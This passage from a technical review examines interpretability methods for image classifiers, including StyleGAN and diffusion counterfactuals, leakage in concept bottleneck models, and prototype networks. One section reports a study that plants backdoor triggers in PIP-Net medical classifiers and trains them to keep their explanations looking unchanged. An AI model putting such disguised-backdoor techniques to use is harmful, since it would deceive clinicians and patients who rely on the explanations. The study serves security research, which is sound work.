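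A separate replication of the same name, by van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), recovered the same top four attributes for the age classifier: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. This mainly confirms the search, because the replication used the original generator's weights. Lang and colleagues had released only one trained model and could not share their training code. When van de Geijn and colleagues wrote their own training code, training was unstable, and they ran out of time to test whether including the classifier improves the coordinates.

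### The cross for global importance

Taeb and colleagues give StyleGAN explanations a tick for visually distinct features and crosses for global importance and guarantees. The cross for global importance is too harsh. AttFind's first round calculates how much each coordinate changes the classifier's score on average over many images, which is a form of global importance. Van de Geijn and colleagues likewise describe this average as an approximate global explanation. The average is specific to one class and one direction of change, but Taeb and colleagues give pre-defined concepts a tick for global importance even though TCAV, which uses such concepts, is also specific to one class. AttFind has an advantage over TCAV because it measures the size of an effect, while TCAV measures only how often the effect is positive.

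Other generative methods can also provide global importance. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses descriptions of the images to score what changed between each original and its counterfactual, then combines the scores over many images.

AttFind's averages are an imperfect measure of importance because they depend on how far the search moves each coordinate, much as CLAP's weights depend on the scale of its concepts. Later rounds of the search also leave out images, so a ranking should take all its averages from the first round.

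The effects of separate changes on the probability need not add up either. Lang and colleagues made three changes to a picture of a sick leaf. Each change alone had little effect on the probability of "healthy", but all three together flipped the prediction. This could happen even if the effects on the logit added up. If the logit starts at −4 and each change adds 1.5, one change raises the probability from 2% to 8%, and three raise it to 62%.

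Other classifiers are not additive at all. Suppose one classifies a leaf as sick if it has spots or yellow edges, and every sick leaf in the sample has both. Removing only the spots or only the yellow edges does not change the prediction, so AttFind would give both properties an average effect of zero, even though the prediction depends only on them.

The cross for guarantees is correct. Lang and colleagues do not prove that a style coordinate matches a true factor, and nothing ensures that the generator can draw every feature the classifier uses. In the retinal test, AttFind found nothing useful until the generator could draw diseased eyes. The 100% success afterwards shows only that the generator could draw enough features to flip each prediction. If the classifier also relied on a mark left by one hospital's camera, and the generator never drew that mark, StylEx could not reveal it.

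### Diffusion models in place of StyleGAN

Another drawback of StylEx is that each classifier needs its own generator, and training one took about a week on eight graphics processors. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists the computation required and the need for people to label the attributes as the method's main disadvantages.

Most recent successors use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder, whose output guides the noise removal and can be edited by users. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, used only one image to find directions in this output that flip a classifier's decisions across a whole dataset. Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, clustered the encoded images to obtain several different counterfactuals for the same class.

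The method in *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to StylEx. Like StylEx, it appends the classifier's score to the encoder's output and penalises changes in the score, and its ranking procedure resembles AttFind. It adds a training objective that encourages each direction to have similar effects on different images, and effects that differ from those of other directions.

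Bourou and colleagues applied it to microscope images of cancer cells treated with a drug. The first direction removed the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) and most of the cells, and the second removed the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei. The third pushed the nuclei together and weakened the red stain. The first two directions both removed the cytoplasm, so the objective did not fully separate the visible changes.

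A different method, also called DiffEx, avoids training a generator. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, ask a vision-language model for a list of attributes and use an existing text-to-image model to edit each one into the pictures. They found, for instance, that adding a collar makes a classifier more likely to label an image "dog". The attributes come with names, but the method can't find any that are missing from the list. Kazimi and colleagues list more attributes than StylEx, such as ten instead of three for wild cats. This is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the comparison counts only the StylEx attributes that Lang and colleagues happened to mention. Kazimi and colleagues also acknowledge that some edits change more than the intended attribute.

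### DiDAE and verified flips

DiDAE, a method from October 2026, tests which directions a classifier responds to and checks each altered image. Bender and Morik (2026) had presented an early version at a workshop, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe the full method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. It edits the embedding z that a pretrained model such as CLIP computes from an image. A dictionary, for example from a sparse autoencoder, supplies directions v_k in the embedding, and each image has a coefficient c_k for each direction. An edit changes one coefficient to a new value c′_k:

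z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k.

The new value is the highest or lowest observed in a set of real images. A diffusion model then generates an image from the edited embedding, while a stored noise code preserves details such as pose and layout. The method does not need a new generator for each classifier.

To rank a dictionary of thousands of directions, DiDAE goes through these steps:

1. It approximates the classifier with a linear model that uses only a few of the directions.
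2. For each image and each of these directions, it calculates whether the edit would flip the linear model. If the linear score is 1.2 and each unit of the coefficient contributes 0.4, the coefficient has to fall by at least 3.
3. It draws the images that pass and runs the real classifier on them.
4. It encodes each drawn image again and counts a verified flip only if the real prediction changed and the coefficient moved in the intended direction.

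The last two steps can change the results substantially. In one experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by filtering the training images so that a jet of water indicated a fireboat rather than a lifeboat. Editing the water-jet direction flipped the linear model's prediction on 444 images and the real classifier's on 109. Of those 109 flips, 92 passed verification, which ranked the planted shortcut first. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-highest count on the linear model, 309, but only four verified flips.

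DiDAE also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, in a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars. It ranked a direction that changed the body of the car ahead of rail tracks, which had 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti, which earlier research had already identified as a shortcut for freight cars. The automatic label "tracks" was imprecise, because the altered images showed that the direction represented a view along receding rails, often with no car. The classifier identified these empty tracks as a freight car.

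#### Using the images to repair a classifier

Bender and colleagues recognise that a prediction may flip because of a meaningless pattern, so they also tested whether the images help to correct a classifier. They trained classifiers on data with a strong shortcut, such as photographs in which blond hair almost always went with one sex. They then generated counterfactuals, kept those that changed only the shortcut, and retrained each classifier on them with the original labels, which should not make it ignore sex if the counterfactuals add only a meaningless pattern.

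The table compares DiDAE with SCE, the strongest competitor, which searches for each counterfactual by repeatedly following gradients. Gain is roughly the percentage of the classifier's remaining error that retraining removes, measured on balanced test images. Diversity measures how different the two counterfactuals for an image are.

| Dataset | Gain: SCE | Gain: DiDAE | Diversity: SCE | Diversity: DiDAE | Images per second: SCE | Images per second: DiDAE |
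|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 90.6 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 0.02 | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | 23.4 | 35.5 | 22.8 | 71.8 | 0.02 | 14.3 |
| Tumour tissue | 22.2 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

DiDAE is much faster than SCE, and on faces it gives more varied images and a better repair. On tumour tissue, its lead in gain is uncertain because its results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. The diversity of 7.9 is also a concern for medical use, since the method rarely found two clearly different ways to change a tumour prediction.

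The repair also depended on a second classifier, trained without the shortcut, to decide which counterfactuals to keep, and a hospital would usually lack such a classifier. When the researchers instead judged each direction once from a collage of examples, the gain on blond hair fell from 32.7 to 20.9, but the gain on the squares stayed about the same.

Verified flips measure global importance more crudely than AttFind's averages, because they count flipped images and ignore how far the score moved. Verification also checks only whether the intended coefficient changed, so it can miss other changes to the image. The edits for rail tracks often redrew the whole scene. Retraining on them raised average accuracy across the groups of cars with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the test set contained only 45 cars with tracks, and the original classifier had misclassified only two of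 them.

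## Audits of concept bottleneck models

The designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) list its concepts in advance, whereas StyleGAN explanations require a search for the features that a trained classifier responds to. If a CBM predicts the label from a weighted sum of its concept scores, the weights show how much each score counts. In 2026, several research groups examined whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. They found that a score for "white belly" may depend mostly on the bird's head, and that scores often carry information about the species beyond what the concepts provide.

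### How the model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into CBMs by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept's labels. A network g computes the concept scores from the image x, and a second network f predicts the label from the scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

They compared three ways of training the two parts:

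- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts. Only after training does f receive g's scores.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's scores, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept losses. A small λ lets the label loss reshape the concept scores.

One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify the bird species in CUB photographs from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

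| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The CBMs matched or beat the ordinary network on X-rays and did somewhat worse on birds. The ordinary network doesn't output concept scores, so the researchers fitted linear classifiers to its features after training, and these made almost three times as many concept errors as the CBMs. The joint bird model weighted each concept's loss by λ = 0.01, a hundredth of the weight on the label loss.

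If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, they can correct the bone spur score, and the model recalculates the arthritis grade. The change in grade shows how the model uses the score, not what causes arthritis. Correcting a score for swelling could make the grade more accurate even if swelling were only a symptom.

For birds, f is a single linear layer with one weight for each pair of species and concept, and these weights are used to measure global importance. For X-rays, f is a small three-layer network, so it has no such weights.

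### Hard scores, soft scores and embeddings

A soft score is a probability such as 0.85, or its logit, while a hard score is a yes or no. Hard CBMs often model how concepts occur together, since a bird with a red breast is more likely to have a red belly. The autoregressive CBM (AR-CBM) predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. The stochastic CBM (SCBM) learns the correlations between concepts, either once for all images (SCBM-G) or separately for each image (SCBM-A).

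A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a list of numbers, often 16, and also reports a single score for the user to read. The final classifier receives the lists. When a user corrects a concept, the model replaces that concept's list with one representing the corrected value, but the new list is also computed from the image and can contain much more information than a yes or no.

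### Measuring leakage

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure a concept score's leakage, meaning what it reveals about the label beyond the concept itself, as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, I(ĉ; y) is how much of it the model's score removes, and I(c; y) is how much the true concept removes. Suppose that four species are equally common and a model gives these scores for "red wings":

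| Species | Red wings | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.85 |
| C | no | 0.15 |
| D | no | 0.05 |

With four species, H(y) is 2 bits. Knowing whether the wings are red halves the possibilities, which gives 1 bit of information. The score identifies the species, which gives 2 bits, so leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove the leakage.

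The example also shows how leakage can make an accurate correction produce a wrong prediction. A user looks at a bird of species B, sees red wings and raises the red-wing score from 0.85 to 1. The final classifier has learned that scores above 0.90 mean species A, so its prediction changes from B to A.

### The concept labels in CUB

Koh and colleagues cleaned CUB's noisy annotations by majority vote within each class. If most crow photographs are annotated as showing black wings, every crow photograph gets that label, even if the wings aren't visible. Most later work on CBMs uses these class-level labels.

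In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the concept labels with the original annotations, in which one person described each photograph. The labels and annotations agreed on only 82% of image–concept pairs, and on 84% when the annotator was certain. Some disagreements came from hidden body parts and some from variation within a species, such as differences between males and females. Others were mistakes, such as a description of the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

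A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score 82% on the class-level labels. The CBM and CEM in the audit scored about 95%. Majority voting corrects some annotators' mistakes, so a model that reported only visible concepts could score above 82%. But a model that correctly reports the colour of a leg outside the picture must have inferred it from the species or from other features.

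The researchers then tested how well the concepts alone identify a species by giving several kinds of classifier the image-level annotations of all 112 concepts but no images. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, while the CBM reached 73% and the CEM 77% from photographs. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations contain errors and photographs show details that yes-or-no labels leave out, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

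The same experiment would be meaningless with class-level labels. Each species has its own fixed list of concepts, so a classifier could always identify the species from its list. Conversely, a network that recognises the species can fill in all 112 concepts without examining any of them.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Part of the CEM's accuracy comes from information outside the scores that a user sees. Saralajew and colleagues fitted new linear classifiers to predict the species from these scores alone. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

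| Model | Concept labels in training | Model's own prediction | From soft scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM | Image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM | Image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

With image-level labels, the CEM loses 15 points when a classifier uses only its scores. A classifier fitted to its embeddings recovers all 15 points, so the missing information was in the embeddings, which the user does not read. A standard CBM has no embeddings, and its smaller losses probably reflect differences in how the new classifier was trained.

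Rounding the scores makes little difference in the first two rows. With class-level labels, a set of yes-or-no answers can identify the species almost as well as the soft scores do, so rounding alone does not remove the species information.

A further experiment tested how that information gets into the scores. The researchers trained models only on class-level concept labels, froze the models, and fitted a linear classifier to the scores. They varied how much of the 224-pixel-wide image each internal feature could cover.

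| Network | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that most of the species information in the first model's scores came from combining distant parts of the image. Saralajew and colleagues add that the 43% is close to what the true concepts support. The match is weaker than it appears, because the local model still agrees with the class-level labels more often than the annotators do, so it must also infer some concepts from the species. When they trained it on image-level labels, the figure was only 25%. The researchers also acknowledge that BagNet differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size.

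Training the local model jointly to predict concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

Concept scores can also carry information through the overall strength of the image's features. A concept score is ordinarily the product of three numbers: the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Only the cosine measures how well the image matches the concept. In one standard CBM, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and images with long feature vectors tended to activate many concepts. Holding both lengths constant cut the accuracy of species classification from 40% to 3%.

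### Looking at the head to judge the tail

In the BagNet-33 model, each concept score comes from a single patch, so the researchers could locate its source without a heatmap. They counted a hit when the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part that the concept describes.

| Body part | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
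| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wings | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Legs | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on class-level labels predicted the attributes of wings, bellies and tails mostly from the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and class-level labels are the same for every bird of a species. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut, because two birds with identical heads can have different labels for their wings. Tails and legs were hard to locate with either kind of label.

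The audit also blurred the body part behind each concept and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the local model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.44, and blurring a random area had much less effect. But the size of the fall showed the same bias, as blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of its concepts by only 0.14.

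In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average fall was only 0.034, about twice the effect of blurring a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores could not have told why. The scale may exaggerate the contrast, since a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers a probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. The audit did not include this test on a standard CBM.

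### Six models on three datasets

CUB is unusual in having many concepts that nearly determine the class. CBM-Bench, published in November 2026, adds two datasets whose concepts are visible parts of objects. PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body". The benchmark's version of Pascal-Part has 20 classes and 89 concepts. The six models trained with concept labels and the ordinary network in the last row all use ResNet50. MCBM is a CBM with a penalty against leakage.

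| Model | Scores | CUB: label | CUB: concepts | PartImageNet: label | PartImageNet: concepts | Pascal-Part: label | Pascal-Part: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | Hard | 72% | 96% | 9% | 98% | 58% | 97% |
| SCBM-A | Hard | 73% | 96% | 10% | 98% | 70% | 96% |
| SCBM-G | Hard | 73% | 96% | 10% | 98% | 52% | 96% |
| CBM | Soft | 70% | 95% | 71% | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| CEM | Embedding | 73% | 96% | 75% | 98% | 81% | 96% |
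| MCBM | Soft | 74% | 72% | 72% | 98% | 83% | 77% |
| Ordinary network | – | 73% | – | 77% | – | 89% | – |

On PartImageNet, the hard models recognise nearly every concept but classify only 9 to 10% of images correctly, because the concepts do not distinguish the classes well. "Quadruped head", for example, is true of every four-legged animal with a visible head, so it cannot separate one species from another. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concepts, and it reached only about 12% accuracy. The standard CBM reached 71% with the same 40 concepts, so most of its accuracy must come from leakage. Its 99% concept accuracy, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that it uses parts to classify images.

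#### Leakage and purity

The leakage measure supports the same conclusion. Leakage was almost zero for the hard models and higher for the soft ones, especially on the two datasets of parts. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the soft models' high concept accuracy limits their leakage, but in the four-species example leakage is 0.5 even though concept accuracy is perfect. The benchmark also averages leakage over the concepts, which can make it look harmless. If forty scores each leak 2% of the information about the label, together they could leak 80%.

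Hard scores on CUB are almost guaranteed to show near-zero leakage. A yes-or-no score cannot carry more information than its own entropy, and with class-level labels the true concept already carries that much about the species. A hard score for "white belly" would therefore show no leakage even if it depended entirely on the bird's head.

Purity measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept and no other. The benchmark calculates how much the two differ, using the variation of information,

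VI = H(c|ĉ) + H(ĉ|c),

which is zero when each determines the other. It turns this into an agreement of 1/(1 + VI), and purity is the average gap between a concept's best match and its second-best. If "red wings" has an agreement of 0.9 with its own score and 0.4 with the score for "red breast", it contributes 0.5.

Hard models had higher purity on all three datasets. Part of this advantage comes from the formula, which counts any variation in a soft score as disagreement, even when the model is uncertain for a good reason, such as a blurred photograph. Purity also depends on the data. If red wings and red breasts always occurred together, a flawless model would get a purity of zero for both concepts.

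#### Spatial grounding

The benchmark tests whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image by drawing a heatmap for the score and calculating what share of the heatmap's positive values falls inside the part's outline. The table gives the range of this share across the six models for three heatmap methods. The second column averages the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for the training images, which is roughly what a uniform heatmap would score.

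| Dataset | Average part's share of the image | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | – | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On Pascal-Part, most results are barely better than those of a uniform heatmap. The results on CUB look better, but its outlines appear to cover the whole bird. If so, a heatmap for "red wings" that highlights the head would still score well.

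The choice of heatmap method changes the models' scores and ranking. On CUB, MCBM ranks last under Grad-CAM but ties for first under input × gradient. The rankings from those two methods have a correlation of −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. Guided Grad-CAM gives every model its highest score, but it is one of the methods that failed the test with randomised weights. These figures support the general finding of weak grounding but are not a basis for choosing between models.

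Another test uses artificial bird images instead of heatmaps. In each image, one attribute replaces another, such as a differently coloured wing. The models trained on CUB detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50 to 61%. One would expect these results from models that recognise a species and output its usual attributes.

### The missing bottleneck

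Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which requires the score z_j to contain all the information about concept c_j but does not prevent it from containing other information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly. When the concepts are not enough to predict the label, the label loss rewards scores that contain extra information.

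Their clearest demonstration uses MPI3D, the synthetic dataset of simple objects. The models had to predict an object's shape from concepts such as colour and size, which carry little information about shape. A hard model reached 24% accuracy, and the standard CBM reached 99.9%. The standard CBM's scores for colour and size evidently also encoded the shape.

The remedy, the minimal CBM or MCBM, adds a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the training loss becomes

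L = L_label + β L_concept + γ Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²/2,

where the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If two red-winged species have scores of 4 and 2, the penalty pulls both towards 3 and the difference between them shrinks. Random noise added to each score helps to drown out whatever difference remains.

With a strong penalty, the scores on MPI3D no longer contained measurable information about a property that the researchers had left off the concept list, and accuracy fell to 25%. On CUB, it fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues consider such losses a sign of success, because the model no longer uses information it was not supposed to have.

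MCBM needs careful tuning. In CBM-Bench, it classified 72% of PartImageNet images correctly, where the true concepts support only about 12% accuracy, so the penalty left most of the leakage in place on that dataset. Its concept accuracy on CUB was also only 72%, compared with about 96% in the original experiments.

Almudévar and colleagues also criticise the usual way of correcting soft scores. A logit has no finite value that means "certainly present", so users set it to the 95th percentile of its values, or to the 5th percentile for "absent". When scores leak, an extreme value can be typical of one species. In their tests, correcting many concepts sometimes increased a standard CBM's errors. Minimal CBMs with a low or medium penalty responded best to corrections.

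### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" cannot reliably recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the label some other way. Banning leakage would therefore make most CBMs too inaccurate to use.

The paper calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation supplies all the label information that the concepts lack, and if each concept's information about the label stays in the component that a correction changes. To encourage this, training penalizes label errors that remain when all the concepts have their true values.

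The main evidence comes from a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed units, which could encode any useful information, reached 73% accuracy, compared with 48% for an independently trained CBM. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid also responded well to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the final weights of the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, out of 522 units in the hybrid model. Two CBMs that differed only in their random seed shared 4.5. Without the additional penalty, the hybrid model and the CBM shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the CBM's weights count as interpretable, so should those of a well-trained leaky model.

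This conclusion goes too far. The five largest weights may agree even when hundreds of small ones jointly determine the prediction. The hybrid model's extra 25 points of accuracy most likely come from the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a strict CBM with the same 22 concepts explains no more and is less accurate. That is a reasonable argument for using the leaky model, as long as nobody treats its named concepts as the whole explanation.

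In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. Even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired, correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount.

The final classifier can learn to depend on the model's mistakes. Suppose the score for "red wings" is always wrong in dark photographs, and an unnamed unit is active in those photographs. The classifier can learn to reverse the score whenever that unit is active. If a user then corrects the score, the classifier reverses the correct value.

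Users will also rarely check every concept, so the researchers tested the effect of correcting only some of them. They trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. These increases were small but tended to be larger when the concept list omitted more of the information that determines the species.

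Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. The share of correction orders with a harmful stage fell to 51%, the largest average increase in loss fell by 93%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

### What the weights measure

When the final layer is linear, its weights describe exactly how the class scores respond to the concept scores. The weights show the global importance of the concepts only if each concept score represents its concept and nothing else, and the audits give several reasons to doubt that.

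With leaky soft scores, the weights can mislead readers about how classes differ. In the four-species example, A has higher "red wings" scores than B, so a linear classifier can separate the two only by giving that concept a larger weight for A. A reader would conclude that red wings favour A over B, although both species have them.

Poor grounding distorts the weights in another way. If a model bases its "forked tail" score on the head, a large weight on that score mainly measures the importance of the head. The calculation from score to label is still correct, but a user who examines the tail is checking the wrong evidence.

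Each concept in a CEM has a list of weights that do not combine into one measure of importance, so Alshami and colleagues instead removed concepts from each model, starting with the most influential for each class, and averaged the accuracy across the removals. On CUB, the average was 10% for the standard CBM and 47% for the CEM. The CEM had spread the information over so many concepts that losing the most important ones reduced its accuracy comparatively little.

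Hard scores give the weights their clearest meaning, because each weight then applies to a plain yes or no. They do not solve the grounding problem, and correlated concepts can still swap weights between training runs. They also require a nearly complete concept list. A hospital with such a list could read a hard model's weights with some confidence, after checking that covering the relevant part of the image changes the score. On PartImageNet, the same kind of model has readable weights but misclassifies nine out of ten images.

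## Tests of prototypes and sparse autoencoders

Prototype networks and sparse autoencoders learn their own features, so they can be used when no complete list of concepts exists. Someone then has to judge from examples what each feature means, and that judgement can be badly wrong.

### How a prototype network classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), whose co-authors include Rudin, introduced the standard prototype network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers. The model also stores ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype, the model finds the closest cell in the grid and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score:

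s = log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)].

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Each species then gets a weighted sum of the similarity scores. Here is a made-up case with two species and two prototypes for each:

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest cell | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Sparrow head | 1.00 | 0.7 |
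| Sparrow wing | 0.25 | 1.6 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the woodpecker scores 6.2 and the sparrow 2.3, which gives "woodpecker" a probability of 98%. The wing is equally close to both wing prototypes, so the difference in scores comes from the head.

Training has three stages. The network first learns to place some part of each photograph near a prototype of the right species and away from prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of its species, and this patch becomes the prototype's picture. The last stage refits the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero. On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet reached 76% to 80% accuracy with six base networks. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 points lower than that of the same network without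 prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six.

Replacing the prototypes could alter predictions, so Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. A correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species leads the runner-up by at least

2m log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)],

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ lies between 0 and 1. With ten prototypes per class, this lead is always more than 20 log 2, or 13.9. The model would have to consider the winner over a million times more likely than the runner-up, so the theorem covers only extremely confident predictions. It also has no bearing on whether a person would see the resemblance.

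The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) explains that researchers count ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable because a simple linear layer makes the decision using only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures that the decision is made this way, but not that the prototypes are meaningful. The FunnyBirds benchmark had already cast doubt on whether they are, because barely half of ProtoPNet's matches touched the same body part as the prototype.

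### A bird classifier with pictures of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a prototype network needs sensible prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a newer design in which each prototype consists of up to four small patches and the maximum similarity is 4. They trained it on CUB, replaced each prototype with the patch from photographs of cars that the network rated most similar, and then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs. In another version, they took the new prototypes from 13 bird species not in CUB.

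The table shows accuracy on CUB in percent.

| Base network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best of these networks lost only 1.5 points, but its explanations now compared birds to cars. In the DeiT-Small version, the main evidence that one bird was a least auklet was its eye's similarity to a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other explanations matched blue birds to blue car bodywork.

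The network measures similarity as closeness between lists of numbers, and two patches can be close for reasons that no person would recognise. Accuracy is plausibly preserved because the prototypes serve as reference points, and distances to enough reference points can determine a position, whatever the points are. So 2,000 similarity scores may describe a bird well enough for the final layer to identify it, even if every prototype is a car. This would also fit the finding that post-hoc concept bottleneck models do almost as well with random concept vectors.

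Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment shows only that neither the architecture nor high accuracy guarantees meaningful prototypes, and a particular network may still have them. The prototypes' contributions also still add up to the class score, so only the pictures are misleading. A user might easily accept a patch from a bird of the wrong species, though they would notice a car at once.

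#### Hidden triggers in medical images

The same trick does not work on PIP-Net, a prototype network that never replaces its prototypes with training patches. Baniecki and Biecek instead gave it a backdoor, fine-tuning it so that a small pattern in one corner of an image would reverse its classification of a skin lesion or a bone X-ray. In the "disguising" attack, they also trained the model to keep its explanation for the altered image close to the one for the clean image. In the "red herring" attack, the explanation could change and might point to convincing but false evidence.

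The disguising attack changed 75% to 91% of predictions, depending on the network and dataset, and the red herring attack changed 78% to 97%. In the most successful disguising attack, on skin lesions, accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. Inspecting the prototypes in advance would not expose the backdoor, because none of the images used to illustrate them contain the trigger. The attacker must control the training, so the danger is greatest for a hospital that uses a model trained by someone else.

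A box around the lesion can fail to reveal the trigger because a cell in the final grid often depends on most of the image, so the cell over the lesion can carry information about a mark in the corner. Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models where security matters, since labels specify what each concept should mean. But they did not attack one, and the audits on CUB found that labels do not ensure that a concept score depends on the right part of the bird.

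### Proposed remedies

Most remedies try to make it clearer what a prototype refers to. A patch of wing doesn't show whether its colour or its shape matters, so the network LucidPPN separates the two, although *OPAL* (2026) notes that LucidPPN needs another model to find the parts first. *ProtoMask* (2025) replaces imprecise heatmaps with outlines from a segmentation program. This makes the location clearer, but many outlines cover most of the object, so some prototypes duplicate each other.

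Duplicates also arise because training pushes every prototype toward the most informative region, such as the head. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), the usual penalties are too weak to prevent this. The paper instead builds on Stiefel geometry, the geometry of sets of perpendicular directions.

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues present PCMNet, which learns regions of varying size and groups them into concepts. They report a 7.2% gain in accuracy over ProtoPNet and PIP-Net when 30% of the image is covered. However, PCMNet also feeds features from outside these regions into the class score, so part of each prediction bypasses the prototypes.

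*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) replaces each learned prototype with a real image part halfway through training. The image part then stays fixed, and the current network computes the prototype's vector from it. This keeps the prototype matched to its image part, but the network could still give a bird's eye and a headlight similar vectors.

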